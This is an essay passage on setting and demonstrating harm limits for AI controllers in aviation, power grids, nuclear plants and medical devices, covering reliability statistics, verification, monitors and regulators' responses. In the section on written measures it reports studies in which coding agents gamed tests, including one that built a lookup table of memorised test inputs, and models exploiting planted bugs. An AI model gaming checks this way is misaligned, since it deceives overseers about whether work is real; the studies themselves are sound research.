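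Despite these difficulties, Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where designers quantify every other risk. Aviation does exempt it, using development assurance levels instead. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case. He worries that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

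Testing can support only much weaker figures than aviation requires. Littlewood calls them "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. If a hundred copies of a program run for a year without failing, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 3.4 in a million per hour, which is more than 3,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

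### Starting with some confidence

The three-billion-hour figure doesn't account for what is already known about the software. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses the underlying problem of what to conclude when an expert is confident in a claim but not certain of it.

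Suppose an expert is 99% confident that an emergency shutdown system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 occasions. The expert has given no opinion about the remaining 1%, and in the worst case the system then fails every time. The chance that it fails on the next occasion could therefore be as high as:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This is a thousand times worse than the figure the expert had in mind, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's doubt.

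Experience without failures can reduce that doubt, because a system that always failed would have failed already. Let θ be an assessor's initial confidence that the software has no dangerous fault at all. After t hours without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a fault that shows up about once in t hours. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared, and a rarer one would do less damage. The chance of a failure in the next hour is then at most about:

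(1 − θ) ÷ θ × 0.37 ÷ t

| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Failure-free hours needed to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|
| 90% | 41 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |
| 99.99% | 37,000 |

A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 3.7 million hours in about 15 months. That is far less than three billion hours, but it supports a weaker claim, which is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. Another drawback is that the passengers on those aircraft are taking part in the test.

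The saving depends on the evidence for the 99% figure. For conventional flight software, an assessor can cite decades of similar programs developed in a similar way. Neural networks have no comparable record, but a proof could provide some of the missing confidence, so each hour of successful operation would count for more. However, if the developer retrains the network, the earlier hours may no longer count.

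### When the model is wrong

A proof covers every case that the world model allows, so it can reach 10⁻⁹ without any waiting, but it doesn't cover cases that the model leaves out. Let p be the verified probability of harm, and δ the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The worst case is again that a wrong model always leads to harm:

real risk ≤ p + δ

If p is one in a billion and δ is 1 in 10,000, the real risk could be slightly above 1 in 10,000. A proof with a p of one in a trillion would make almost no difference, and neither proof by itself can support a claim below 1 in 10,000.

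A δ of 1 in 10,000 is already optimistic. In 2008, the FDA accepted a patient simulator that left out the rise in glucose around dawn, and the simulator lacked it until 2017.

The formula is very pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong model need not cause a crash in the first hour. If it causes crashes at a rate of h per hour, then:

average crash rate ≤ p + δ × h

With h at 1 in 100,000, the second term falls to one in a billion and the total is two in a billion, which is within the range the FAA may accept. A designer can therefore bring the total into that range by limiting the harm that follows from a wrong model. But someone must also find evidence for h, which describes how the aircraft behaves in conditions the model's builders failed to foresee.

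The same difficulty affects the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which ε is the chance of model error at each step. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. To keep the total chance of error below 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nobody could measure an error rate that small, for the same reason that nobody can test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

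ε may also differ between controllers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that AI systems learn from data, that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a model wrongly rates one action in a thousand as excellent, a controller that chooses at random will rarely pick that action, but one that compares all thousand and takes the highest-rated may pick it every time. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to optimise against.

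Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They would include the uncertainty in the model, so that the verifier gives a weaker guarantee when the model is less certain. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but in the example above it would weaken to about 1 in 10,000. They would also replace precise predictions with cautious ranges, particularly for people's behaviour, and have the verifier check every behaviour within the range. This can make δ much smaller, but a controller that has to allow for almost any behaviour may be too cautious to be useful.

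They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least puts them where people can examine them. This is a good reason to prefer a proof to tests with hidden assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true. Their other broad argument is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a plan that works 99 times in 100 is reliable enough to be dangerous, and a model with the same error rate is nearly useless for supporting a one-in-a-billion claim.

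### Monitors and backup controllers

The more promising replies rely on safeguards after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if any appear.

The water tank model assumes that households draw at most 2 centimetres a minute. If new houses raise this to 3, the pump can't keep up and the level falls by 1 centimetre a minute. A monitor that compares each reading with the model's prediction can raise the alarm almost immediately. If the level is near 50 at that point, a backup controller has about 40 minutes to open a reserve supply before the level reaches 10.

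A stuck sensor is much harder to catch. If it always reads 50, the controller leaves the pump off, since it pumps only when the level is below 50. The monitor receives a steady reading, which fits the model if nobody is using water. The real level could reach 10 in 20 minutes without an alarm. A monitor can detect a model error only if the error affects something it measures, so this tank needs a second sensor, as did the 737 MAX's MCAS software.

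The backup has to work in conditions that the main controller has just failed to handle. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car wouldn't be safe. They propose giving the backup a more limited specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A car's backup, for example, might only have to slow down and stop without hitting anything. They also suggest letting the AI operate for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over control. A shorter period leaves fewer steps to verify, but the system has to be able to reach a safe state whenever the period ends, which is easier for a car than for an aircraft halfway across an ocean.

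Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar design, with a simple, thoroughly checked "guard" around the complex component, because they think the available tests of learned components give very low confidence. A guard works well when checking an action is easier than choosing one, and when a few measurements are enough to define the safe region. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system can rely on a few readings such as temperature and pressure, without a detailed model of the core. A second, independently developed AI would probably make the system safer as well, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to add less confidence, because nobody can assume that the two AIs fail independently.

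A borrowed standard usually doesn't separate the failure rate from the confidence in it. A failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour is a stronger claim at 95% confidence than at 60%. The Assurance 2.0 method requires the developer to write out the full safety argument so that each step follows logically from the evidence. Reviewers can attach a specific doubt, called a defeater, to any step. The developer must then refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

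The method also separates what someone has measured from what they want to conclude. A verifier shows that the controller meets its limit in the world model, but a regulator wants to know whether it meets that limit in the real aircraft. Defeaters for the step from model to aircraft might be that a sensor could stick or that the model doesn't include ice. Listing them doesn't produce a value for δ, which still depends partly on expert judgement, but it gives the experts specific doubts to debate.

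### Proofs about neural networks

The calculations so far assume a value for p, but it is hard to prove anything about a neural network. For example, suppose a tiny network has two neurons and one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

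A quick method looks at each neuron separately. Each can reach 1, so the method can't rule out a total of 2, and the proof fails. But the two neurons are never active together, so if the verifier considers positive and negative inputs separately, the total never exceeds 1 and the proof succeeds. Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers use quick bounds to rule out most cases and split only where they have to.

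ACAS Xu is a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of costs took up about two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, to reproduce it in a few megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of the networks, including that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved most of the properties, ran out of time on some checks, and found inputs that violated others.

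This was a landmark for verification, but the properties concern the network's advice in certain situations. They don't rule out collisions, which also depend on the sensors and on how both aircraft move. Later verifiers can handle image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove a narrower property. They show that small changes to one particular image don't change the network's answer, which doesn't guarantee the same for images that weren't checked.

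Neither kind of result is a failure rate, because a proof can establish which inputs a network might mishandle but not how often flights produce those inputs. That frequency has to come from the world model.

### The FAA's runway study

In July 2026, Paul and colleagues published a study for the FAA that tested how far certification can get with a neural network, using a hypothetical level A runway system. The network is tiny by current standards. Software crops each camera image and shrinks it to a grid of 8 by 16 grey squares. These 128 numbers pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, which estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The network's makers simplified the images so that a verification tool could analyse the network. They trained it on about 179,000 images of one runway in a flight simulator, all from a camera on the aircraft's right wing. In tests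 on another 26,000 images, its mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in daytime conditions.

Stanford researchers had earlier proved that a similar network would keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway. Nobody has a formal description of all the images a real camera might take, so their proof covered every image that a second neural network could generate. This second network was part of the world model, and the guarantee depended on how well its images matched those from a real camera.

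Paul and colleagues use a structured argument instead of a proof. They accept that a network can always give a wrong answer to an ordinary image it hasn't seen before, and that it can't detect this by itself. They therefore use three cameras, each with its own network, and require the flight computer to announce a failure if all three answers disagree for ten cycles in a row. This helps if the networks make different mistakes. If they were copies of one network and all misread a wet runway at night in the same way, they would agree and the computer would not announce a failure. Paul and colleagues offer the arrangement only as a simple example. In the version without a pilot, something would also have to act on the announcement.

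The argument has to establish that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the network delivers it, and that any additional behaviour has no unacceptable effect. The FAA and NASA are considering these three properties as an alternative route to certification for software that existing standards don't suit. The argument for each property depends on premises, such as that the training data reflect the conditions the aircraft will meet.

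The study makes a good case for organising the evidence in this way, but it doesn't show that the runway system would qualify for level A, because it doesn't supply the evidence and its list of possible failures is deliberately incomplete. It also leaves open how to assign a failure probability to an AI model, as engineers do for ordinary sensors. A developer would need that probability to compare the system with the one-in-a-billion limit.

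### Which limits are within reach

The borrowed limits require very different amounts of evidence. The table uses 95% confidence and assumes no failures during the test, except for the medical trial, which compares success rates.

| Limit | Evidence needed | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic condition in flight, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | Ten times the lifetime flying of 5,000 aircraft |
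| Major condition in flight, 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 100 aircraft for a year |
| One electricity shortage in ten years | 30 years | One grid for a generation |
| Island battery empty in at most 3.7% of peak hours | 80 peak hours | Four years |
| AI dosing at most 10 percentage points worse | About 340 patients in each group | One clinical trial |

Trials can directly test whether an AI system meets medicine's non-inferiority margins, because those margins are large. Rare harms need more patients, but a widely used device accumulates hours of use quickly. Three billion hours is about 342,000 patient-years, so an insulin system with 342,000 users would reach it in a year. Even a limit as strict as aviation's could therefore be testable for such a device, but only after it went on sale and only if the manufacturer did not change the software during that time.

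The reliability of a whole electricity grid is difficult to observe, but one controller's share of it can be much easier. On the imaginary island, engineers can check whether the battery is charged at each peak instead of waiting for shortages. Four years may still be too short, because eighty peak hours from a few cold spells are not eighty independent tests. A proof would also be more useful here, because the battery controller can add at most 2.7 hours of loss-of-load expectation a year, even if its world model is completely wrong. A 1% chance of a wrong model therefore adds at most 0.027 hours, well within the controller's allowance of 0.1. This reasoning doesn't extend to an AI that controls voltage from moment to moment, since one bad decision might black out the whole grid.

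No one can show that an AI able to cause a crash by itself meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per hour. Designers may be able to avoid this problem by adding a simple conventional controller that can take over safely whenever the AI fails. Certifiers might then classify an AI failure as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Designers could collect much of the 300,000 hours of evidence needed for that limit on ordinary flights, by recording the AI's recommendations while pilots keep control, although this wouldn't show how the aircraft responds when the AI is flying it. The one-in-a-billion limit would still apply to the AI and the conventional controller failing together, so designers would have to show that no single fault could disable both.

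## Does a standard still protect people when an AI system runs up to its limit?

Only just meeting a standard can make people less safe if the sector normally does much better than the standard requires. This often happens because the people who run dangerous systems worry about accidents and blame. They also seldom know exactly how close they are to the limit, so they leave a safety margin. An AI system with a good model and instructions to cut costs could use up that margin without breaking its specification.

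### From an hour a decade to three hours a year

Britain's standard allows a loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) of 3 hours a year. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2026/27* (2026) forecasts less than 0.1 hours for that winter, as did NESO's *Winter Outlook 2024/25* and *Winter Outlook 2025/26* for theirs. If an AI system decided how much spare capacity to pay for, and cut it until LOLE reached the limit, the expected hours of shortfall would rise at least thirtyfold, from less than one hour a decade to three hours a year.

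No one would lose power in most of those hours, because LOLE includes shortfalls that the operator can cover with emergency measures. But if the same share of shortfalls led to disconnections, disconnections would also become thirty times as common. That share would probably rise, since shortfalls tend to be deeper on a grid with less spare capacity.

An AI system that ran up to its limit would not be malfunctioning. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider a controller that earns rewards while keeping its expected total of some harm within a limit. They prove that if the highest reward can be earned only by breaking the limit, every controller that earns the most reward possible within the limit has an expected total harm equal to it.

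Suppose a cautious controller causes 1 hour of shortfall a year and a cheaper one causes 9. The owner could pick one at random each year, with a 1 in 4 chance of picking the cheaper one. The expected shortfall is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3 hours a year. This meets the limit at a lower average cost than always using the cautious controller, so the cautious controller wasn't the best option.

Fan and colleagues regard it as a defect that common training methods often stop short of the limit. Their own method increases the harm whenever the controller is safer than it has to be. On a standard simulated navigation task, it earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted specifications that a system could satisfy completely, so that it had no reason to keep optimising. This works only if the system is not also told to save money.

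### What the spare margin costs

Perhaps the system should use the margin. The 3-hour standard came from comparing the cost of new capacity with the value of the electricity it would save. When LOLE is 0.1 hours, an extra kilowatt of capacity each year costs £47 and saves 0.1 kilowatt-hours, worth £1.70 on the official figures. On this reasoning, customers are paying for protection they wouldn't choose to buy.

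The 0.1 hours is a forecast for the central case, and Britain's planners also allow for worse cases, which makes the comparison less damning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that new power stations open on time, giving an LOLE of 0.1 hours, and a 10% chance that several don't, giving 25 hours. The average is 2.6 hours, which is close to the limit even though the central forecast is far below it. The expert panel that reports to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero notes that three reviews of Britain's capacity purchases have described this cautious approach as cost-effective.

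A verifier that had to cover both scenarios would preserve much of this margin. It would preserve less if the world model contained only the central case. It would not preserve the margin that protects against errors in the model itself. For example, after reviewing the previous winter, NESO again raised its estimate of peak demand for 2026/27. A grid with spare capacity can absorb a correction like that, but a grid running exactly at the 3-hour limit would exceed it.

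Operators also pay for caution day to day. According to Eastern Eye's *Why did Britain's grid operator make a rare call for extra power*, NESO forecast that it would be 1,388 MW short of the spare capacity it wanted for the morning of 9 November 2026. It asked generators for more and cancelled the request shortly after nine, when the gap had closed. NESO said there was no risk to customers. The previous Friday, it had paid £2,500 per megawatt-hour for some imports, more than ten times the market price earlier that week.

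Officials value a lost megawatt-hour at about £17,000. On those figures, ignoring the value of the imported energy itself, the purchase makes sense only if customers would otherwise have had at least a 15% chance of losing that power. A cost-cutting controller would not buy if the chance were lower. This might well save money over many winters, as long as the controller estimated the chance correctly.

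### Equal hours, unequal harm

Two grids can have the same LOLE and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each has an expected 3 hours of shortfall a year, but one is short by 100 MW in those hours and the other by 3,000 MW. The first fails to supply 300 MWh and the second 9,000 MWh. At the official British value of lost load, those losses come to about £5 million and £153 million.

An AI system limited only by LOLE could make this worse. Suppose a grid will be 300 MW short between five and six o'clock, and 90 MW short between six and seven. The system controls an empty battery that returns 90% of the energy put into it.

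| | Battery left empty | Battery charged at five |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from five to six | 300 MW | 400 MW |
| Shortfall from six to seven | 90 MW | 0 |
| Hours of shortfall | 2 | 1 |
| Energy not supplied | 390 MWh | 400 MWh |

The system halves the hours of shortfall by taking another 100 MW from the grid when some homes have already lost power. As a result, more homes lose power at five o'clock, and customers receive less energy overall. A human operator would be unlikely to think of this and would have trouble defending it to the people in those homes.

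This is an example of Goodhart's law. Hours of shortfall are a reasonable guide to harm when cold weather and broken generators cause them, because longer shortages are then usually worse. They stop being one when a controller can rearrange the shortages to reduce the number of hours.

### Experiments with written measures

In recent experiments, some AI systems have met a written measure but missed its purpose. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained controllers for simulated robots. A robot incurs a cost whenever it breaks a safety rule, and the average cost per run must not exceed 25. On a task that involved pushing an object, one controller averaged 20 over its test runs, within the limit. But its worst tenth of runs averaged 204, about eight times the limit, even though its training penalised unusually high costs. Another controller averaged only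 8 on this task, but its worst tenth averaged 76. Neither made real progress with the pushing. The results show that a safe average can hide very unsafe runs, but not that the controllers were exploiting the average.

Coding agents provide examples closer to cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents written specifications for 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query.

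The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some, and giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably help. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

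Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. That seems too broad, because an honest programmer in a hurry might also write features that work separately and fail together, although the compiler is much harder to explain as an honest mistake.

Requiring a complete proof would have caught the compiler, because a proof covers every input, not just the tested ones. It would not have stopped the battery controller, which meets its specification by reducing the hours of shortfall. Proof cannot correct a specification that differs from what people wanted.

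A developer also cannot rely on a model's good record in other settings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games that offered ways to cheat, including planted bugs. A model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another, and results differed even between games with the same kind of loophole. A model that behaved well in a simulated power grid might still exploit a badly chosen measure in a hospital.

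### One controller in many places

Many standards work well partly because failures in different places are independent. Suppose a hundred islands each have a 1% chance of a blackout in any year. If the causes are unrelated, about one island a year loses power and its neighbours can send generators. The chance that ten or more lose power in the same year is about 1 in 13 million.

Now suppose all the islands install the same AI controller, and every blackout comes from a software fault that affects all the copies at once. Each island still has a 1% chance of a blackout each year, so each still meets the limit. But about once a century, all hundred islands lose power on the same day, and no neighbour has power to spare.

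The harm from a shared fault depends on what triggers it. If the fault appears only when a sensor sticks, it will probably affect one island first, and engineers can then fix every copy before it happens again. In that case, identical software is an advantage. But a faulty update or a cyberattack can reach all the islands before anyone can learn from the first failure.

Aviation's limit also doesn't account for this difference. In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that flies 300 million hours in its lifetime, a single catastrophic failure condition at the limit would cause an expected 0.3 crashes. That figure could come from a 30% chance of losing one aircraft or a 0.03% chance of losing a thousand at once. Regulators would be unlikely to find these equally acceptable, even though the rate per flight hour is the same.

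### Ten times as many hours

A fixed hourly limit permits more harm as use grows. Suppose every aircraft in a fleet has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Together, they would cause an average of one crash every 10 million hours. If the fleet flies 10 million hours a year, it will average one crash a year. If AI pilots make flying so cheap that the fleet flies 100 million hours a year, it will average ten, even though every aircraft still meets the standard. To keep the average at one, regulators would have to lower the limit for each condition to one in ten billion.

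Passengers may have little reason to object, since an hour in the air is as safe as before and more people can afford to fly. If the new flights replace more dangerous journeys, total deaths could fall. The same possibility matters when regulators compare automated cars with human drivers. People who live under the flight path are worse off, because they face ten times the risk and may never fly.

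A yearly limit such as LOLE avoids part of this problem, because the hours it allows don't increase with use. But three hours without electricity do more harm once people also depend on it to heat their homes and charge their cars.

### Adding more limits

The obvious remedy is to use more than one measure. Under a limit of 1,000 megawatt-hours on expected unserved energy, the grid that is 300 short would pass and the one that is 9,000 short would fail. The limit would also make the battery trick less attractive. The panel for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero quotes NESO on the need to develop new measures of adequacy to complement existing ones such as LOLE. Texas already limits how often shortages happen, how long they last and how deep they are.

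Each new measure needs its own limit, and a cost-cutting system may reach several limits at once. Planners therefore have to decide whether they would accept the worst combination that the limits allow. They also have to decide whose losses matter, because neither LOLE nor unserved energy distinguishes between brief power cuts shared across a city and repeated cuts to one poor district.

Another remedy is to limit severity directly. Tetteh and Fleming tried this by applying the limit of 25 to the average of the worst tenth of runs. Several methods met this limit and still performed well with simulated walking and running robots that had to stay below a set speed, but no method did both with robots that had to find their way among many hazards. On one navigation task, the robots' performance fell almost to nothing as the researchers penalised costs more heavily, yet the worst tenth of runs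 still averaged above about 130.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest a severity limit works when a controller can reliably be safe and useful in the same run. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because every success came from one family of tasks and every failure from the other, and most results are based on only three training runs. A failure to meet the limit is still useful to a regulator because it shows the controller isn't ready.

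Someone has to choose what fraction of runs to count as the worst cases. If one run in a thousand causes a loss of 1,000 and the rest cause none, the worst tenth of runs averages a loss of only 10, which meets the limit of 25. Averaging only the worst thousandth would reveal the disaster, but estimating that average takes far more data. To limit shared failures, a regulator could apply the limit to all sites together, for example by allowing no more than five islands to be without power at once. That might require staggered updates or different software on different islands, and the regulator would have to decide how much worse a second controller could be and still be worth using for the sake of variety.

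Limits can also apply to single actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a limit on each action that depends on the remaining harm budget, the remaining time and the circumstances. This prevents a system from taking one very harmful action and still complying because its average is good. In the simplest version, which divides the remaining budget by the remaining time, a system that did no harm for the first half of the year could do twice the original daily limit in the second half. Regulators would have to decide whether a system's past safety should allow it to do more harm later.

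### No worse than today

A no-worse-than-today condition would protect the existing margin. With π as the AI system, π₀ as the present way of running the grid and m as the world model:

LOLE(π, m) ≤ LOLE(π₀, m)

In Britain this would lower the limit from 3 hours to below 0.1 hours. It should supplement the standard rather than replace it, because on a grid with 8 hours of expected shortfall it would accept another 8.

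The comparison is meaningful only if both sides use the same model. In October 2026, NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026) put the coming winter's spare margin at 5.9 GW, up from 5.5 GW in June. The increase came from a better assessment method, not a change in the outlook. If a developer measured today's grid with the June method and the AI's grid with the October one, the AI's grid could have 0.4 GW less real capacity and the comparison would show no loss.

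Regulators also have to choose which year counts as "today". If they compare each new version with the last one and allow even a small loss, performance can gradually decline, as it can in drug trials. If they fix the baseline permanently, they may preserve a margin that made sense only for an older grid. A strict condition also rules out every saving that increases the risk, even if most customers would welcome it. Regulators could let LOLE rise to half an hour if customers received most of the savings, but they would then be deciding for customers how much reliability to give up in return.

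### Capping the total

A cap on total harm accounts for growth in use. If regulators allow an expected one crash a year across a whole industry and flying increases tenfold, the crash rate per hour must fall to a tenth of what it was. A verifier can't check compliance by examining one aircraft, because it depends on how many others are flying. Regulators would have to divide the cap among companies and decide what happens when a new company wants to enter.

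For a medical device, a cap could do more harm than it prevents. Suppose an automated insulin system causes one coma a year among every 1,000 users, and the injections it replaces cause three. A cap of ten comas a year would stop the manufacturer at 10,000 users, and everyone turned away would keep the more dangerous treatment. Regulators could avoid this by counting only the harm beyond what patients would otherwise have suffered. They would then need to estimate that harm for patients who haven't used the device yet, and keep revising the estimate as other treatments improve.

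## What have regulators added when AI entered their sector?

When AI entered their sectors, regulators mostly kept their existing limits and principles and added requirements on data, monitoring and updates. In aviation, they also plan to keep AI out of the most dangerous functions for now. This suggests they still accept the old standards as a description of tolerable harm, but doubt that the old methods can show whether a system that learned its behaviour meets them. Driving is different because nobody had set a permitted failure rate for drivers.

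### Aviation

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects its rules for aircraft to be adequate for AI, because they only require a system to do its job and its failures to be suitably rare or harmless. But it considers its guidance on software inadequate.

That guidance depends on tracing every part of a program to a written requirement. If a program blocks reverse thrust in flight, an engineer can point to the line of code that does it and the requirement behind it. But a neural network that recognises runways consists of thousands of learned numbers, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them satisfies. For failure analysis, engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the consequences, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. It suggests extensive stress testing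 and new assurance methods, which may include criteria for choosing formal methods (the techniques a verifier uses).

The industry's standards bodies had already reached the same conclusion in 2021, when SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analysed why existing standards could not be used reliably for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have since been writing a new standard. Their draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), does not change the standards for whole systems and still requires the usual hazard assessment. It adds "learning assurance", which covers the training data, the training process and the performance of the finished model.

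Developers also can't use the draft for any function above development assurance level C, which corresponds to a major failure. The hypothetical runway system in the FAA's 2026 study was at level A, so the draft would offer it no route to approval, however strong the developer's proof. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the learning must end before the system enters service. An equivalent standard for electricity would exclude a grid controller trained by trial and error, like SAGEflex's.

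SAE and EUROCAE justify the ceiling on the grounds that the technology is new. The ceiling also falls roughly where testing stops being practical. Demonstrating the limit for a major failure takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, and demonstrating the limit for a hazardous failure would take 30 million.

The standard is late. Its first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

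European regulators are taking a similar approach. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and that its work concentrates on the additional evidence and controls that AI needs. Applicants would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and watch for declining performance in service. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role and the training to perform it, and the 737 MAX crashes are a good argument for requiring both.

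EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. It told a trade magazine (Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*) that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. Developers could retrain a model offline and release the new version through a controlled process. By September 2026, consultation had closed but EASA had not yet answered the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's research is well ahead of its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft technical paper on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with no person present.

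The ban on learning in service also makes verification easier, because a proof covers one version of a system. The FAA says each new version of a trained model would have to go through safety assurance again. A system that keeps learning in flight would need assurance of the learning process itself, and the FAA thinks this might require new regulations.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. This could mean the same limit on harm or the same kind of evidence. A neural network might meet the limit but can't meet a requirement to trace every part of its design. The association appears to want both, since it considers "black box" systems unsuitable. The FAA and EASA are trying to keep the limit while changing the evidence they require. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning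 in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report held by the US national transport library, likewise recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

The FAA wants to start with AI functions whose failure would have minor effects, and with small drones, where it might accept level D even for a system that could cause loss of control. It hopes to learn from these uses what evidence more dangerous functions would need. So adopting the one-in-a-billion limit does not by itself give a developer a specification that certifiers know how to accept, though the FAA's caution doesn't show that aviation's numerical limits are wrong for AI.

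### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges plants against a set of safety assessment principles. It commissioned the consultancy Adelard to examine whether these would work for AI. The resulting study, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), found the principles strong but concluded that inspectors would need help interpreting the supporting guidance.

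When applied to AI, the duty to understand a plant's safety systems could mean being able to explain why a system took an action, or being able to predict what it will do with any given input. Adelard considered neither feasible for most commercial AI products. A verifier could instead prove that, within the world model, a controller never lets a reactor's temperature exceed a limit. The proof wouldn't explain how the controller decides, so ONR would have to judge whether having it counts as understanding the system.

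Another principle requires the highest level of safety that is "reasonably practicable", so a specification that only sets a limit is incomplete. Suppose an AI system keeps the chance of a dangerous failure at 1 in 10,000 a year, exactly on its limit, and a cheap second sensor would halve that chance. The system meets its specification, but an operator who left out the sensor would probably breach the principle. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted a system to be able to stop optimising once it met its specification, whereas ONR expects the operator to keep looking for affordable improvements.

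ONR normally asks for evidence that the developers of safety software followed excellent practice and that independent tests support the result. Both kinds of evidence are harder to provide for AI. Adelard asked which development practices would count as excellent for machine learning, and how to comprehensively test a system that takes in so many kinds of data.

Five years later, Adelard was still concerned about the lack of a clear target. Its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) observes that AI applications generally have no specification of expected behaviour, which makes their hazards very difficult to analyse. A failure rate borrowed from an existing sector standard doesn't fill this gap, because someone still has to decide which of the system's actions count as failures.

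Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its monitors and operators, before the AI component, and looking for uses where the rest of the system can tolerate the AI's uncertain reliability. The regulator tried out AI case studies in a regulatory "sandbox" in 2023, published its strategy in April 2024, and issued a joint paper with the American and Canadian regulators that September. These steps build experience and shared expectations without changing the established principles.

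### Medical devices that change

Manufacturers of medical software often want to retrain a product on data from new patients or adapt it to new equipment. In the United States, they normally need the FDA's authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Applying this rule to every new version could leave patients with outdated software for months, but waiving it would let a device gradually become different from the one the FDA reviewed.

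In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve planned changes to devices in advance. Under the agency's guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the criteria that a new version must meet. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without submitting a new application.

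Suppose a program looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining for new scanners, as long as each version detects at least 90% of strokes and clears at least 85% of healthy patients. A new version detects 93% of strokes but clears only 84% of healthy patients. It may well save lives, since a missed stroke is usually worse than a false alarm, but the manufacturer can't release it under the plan because it fails the second criterion. The FDA would have to consider the trade-off in a new application.

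The FDA has kept its general standard, that a device must be reasonably safe and effective, and added a specification for how a particular device may change. This is one of the closest existing practices to a harm specification for AI, because the manufacturer and regulator agree on the criteria before anyone knows how the next version will perform. They set these criteria separately for each product, so a developer can borrow the format of another product's plan, but the figures of 90% and 85% would make no sense for an insulin pump.

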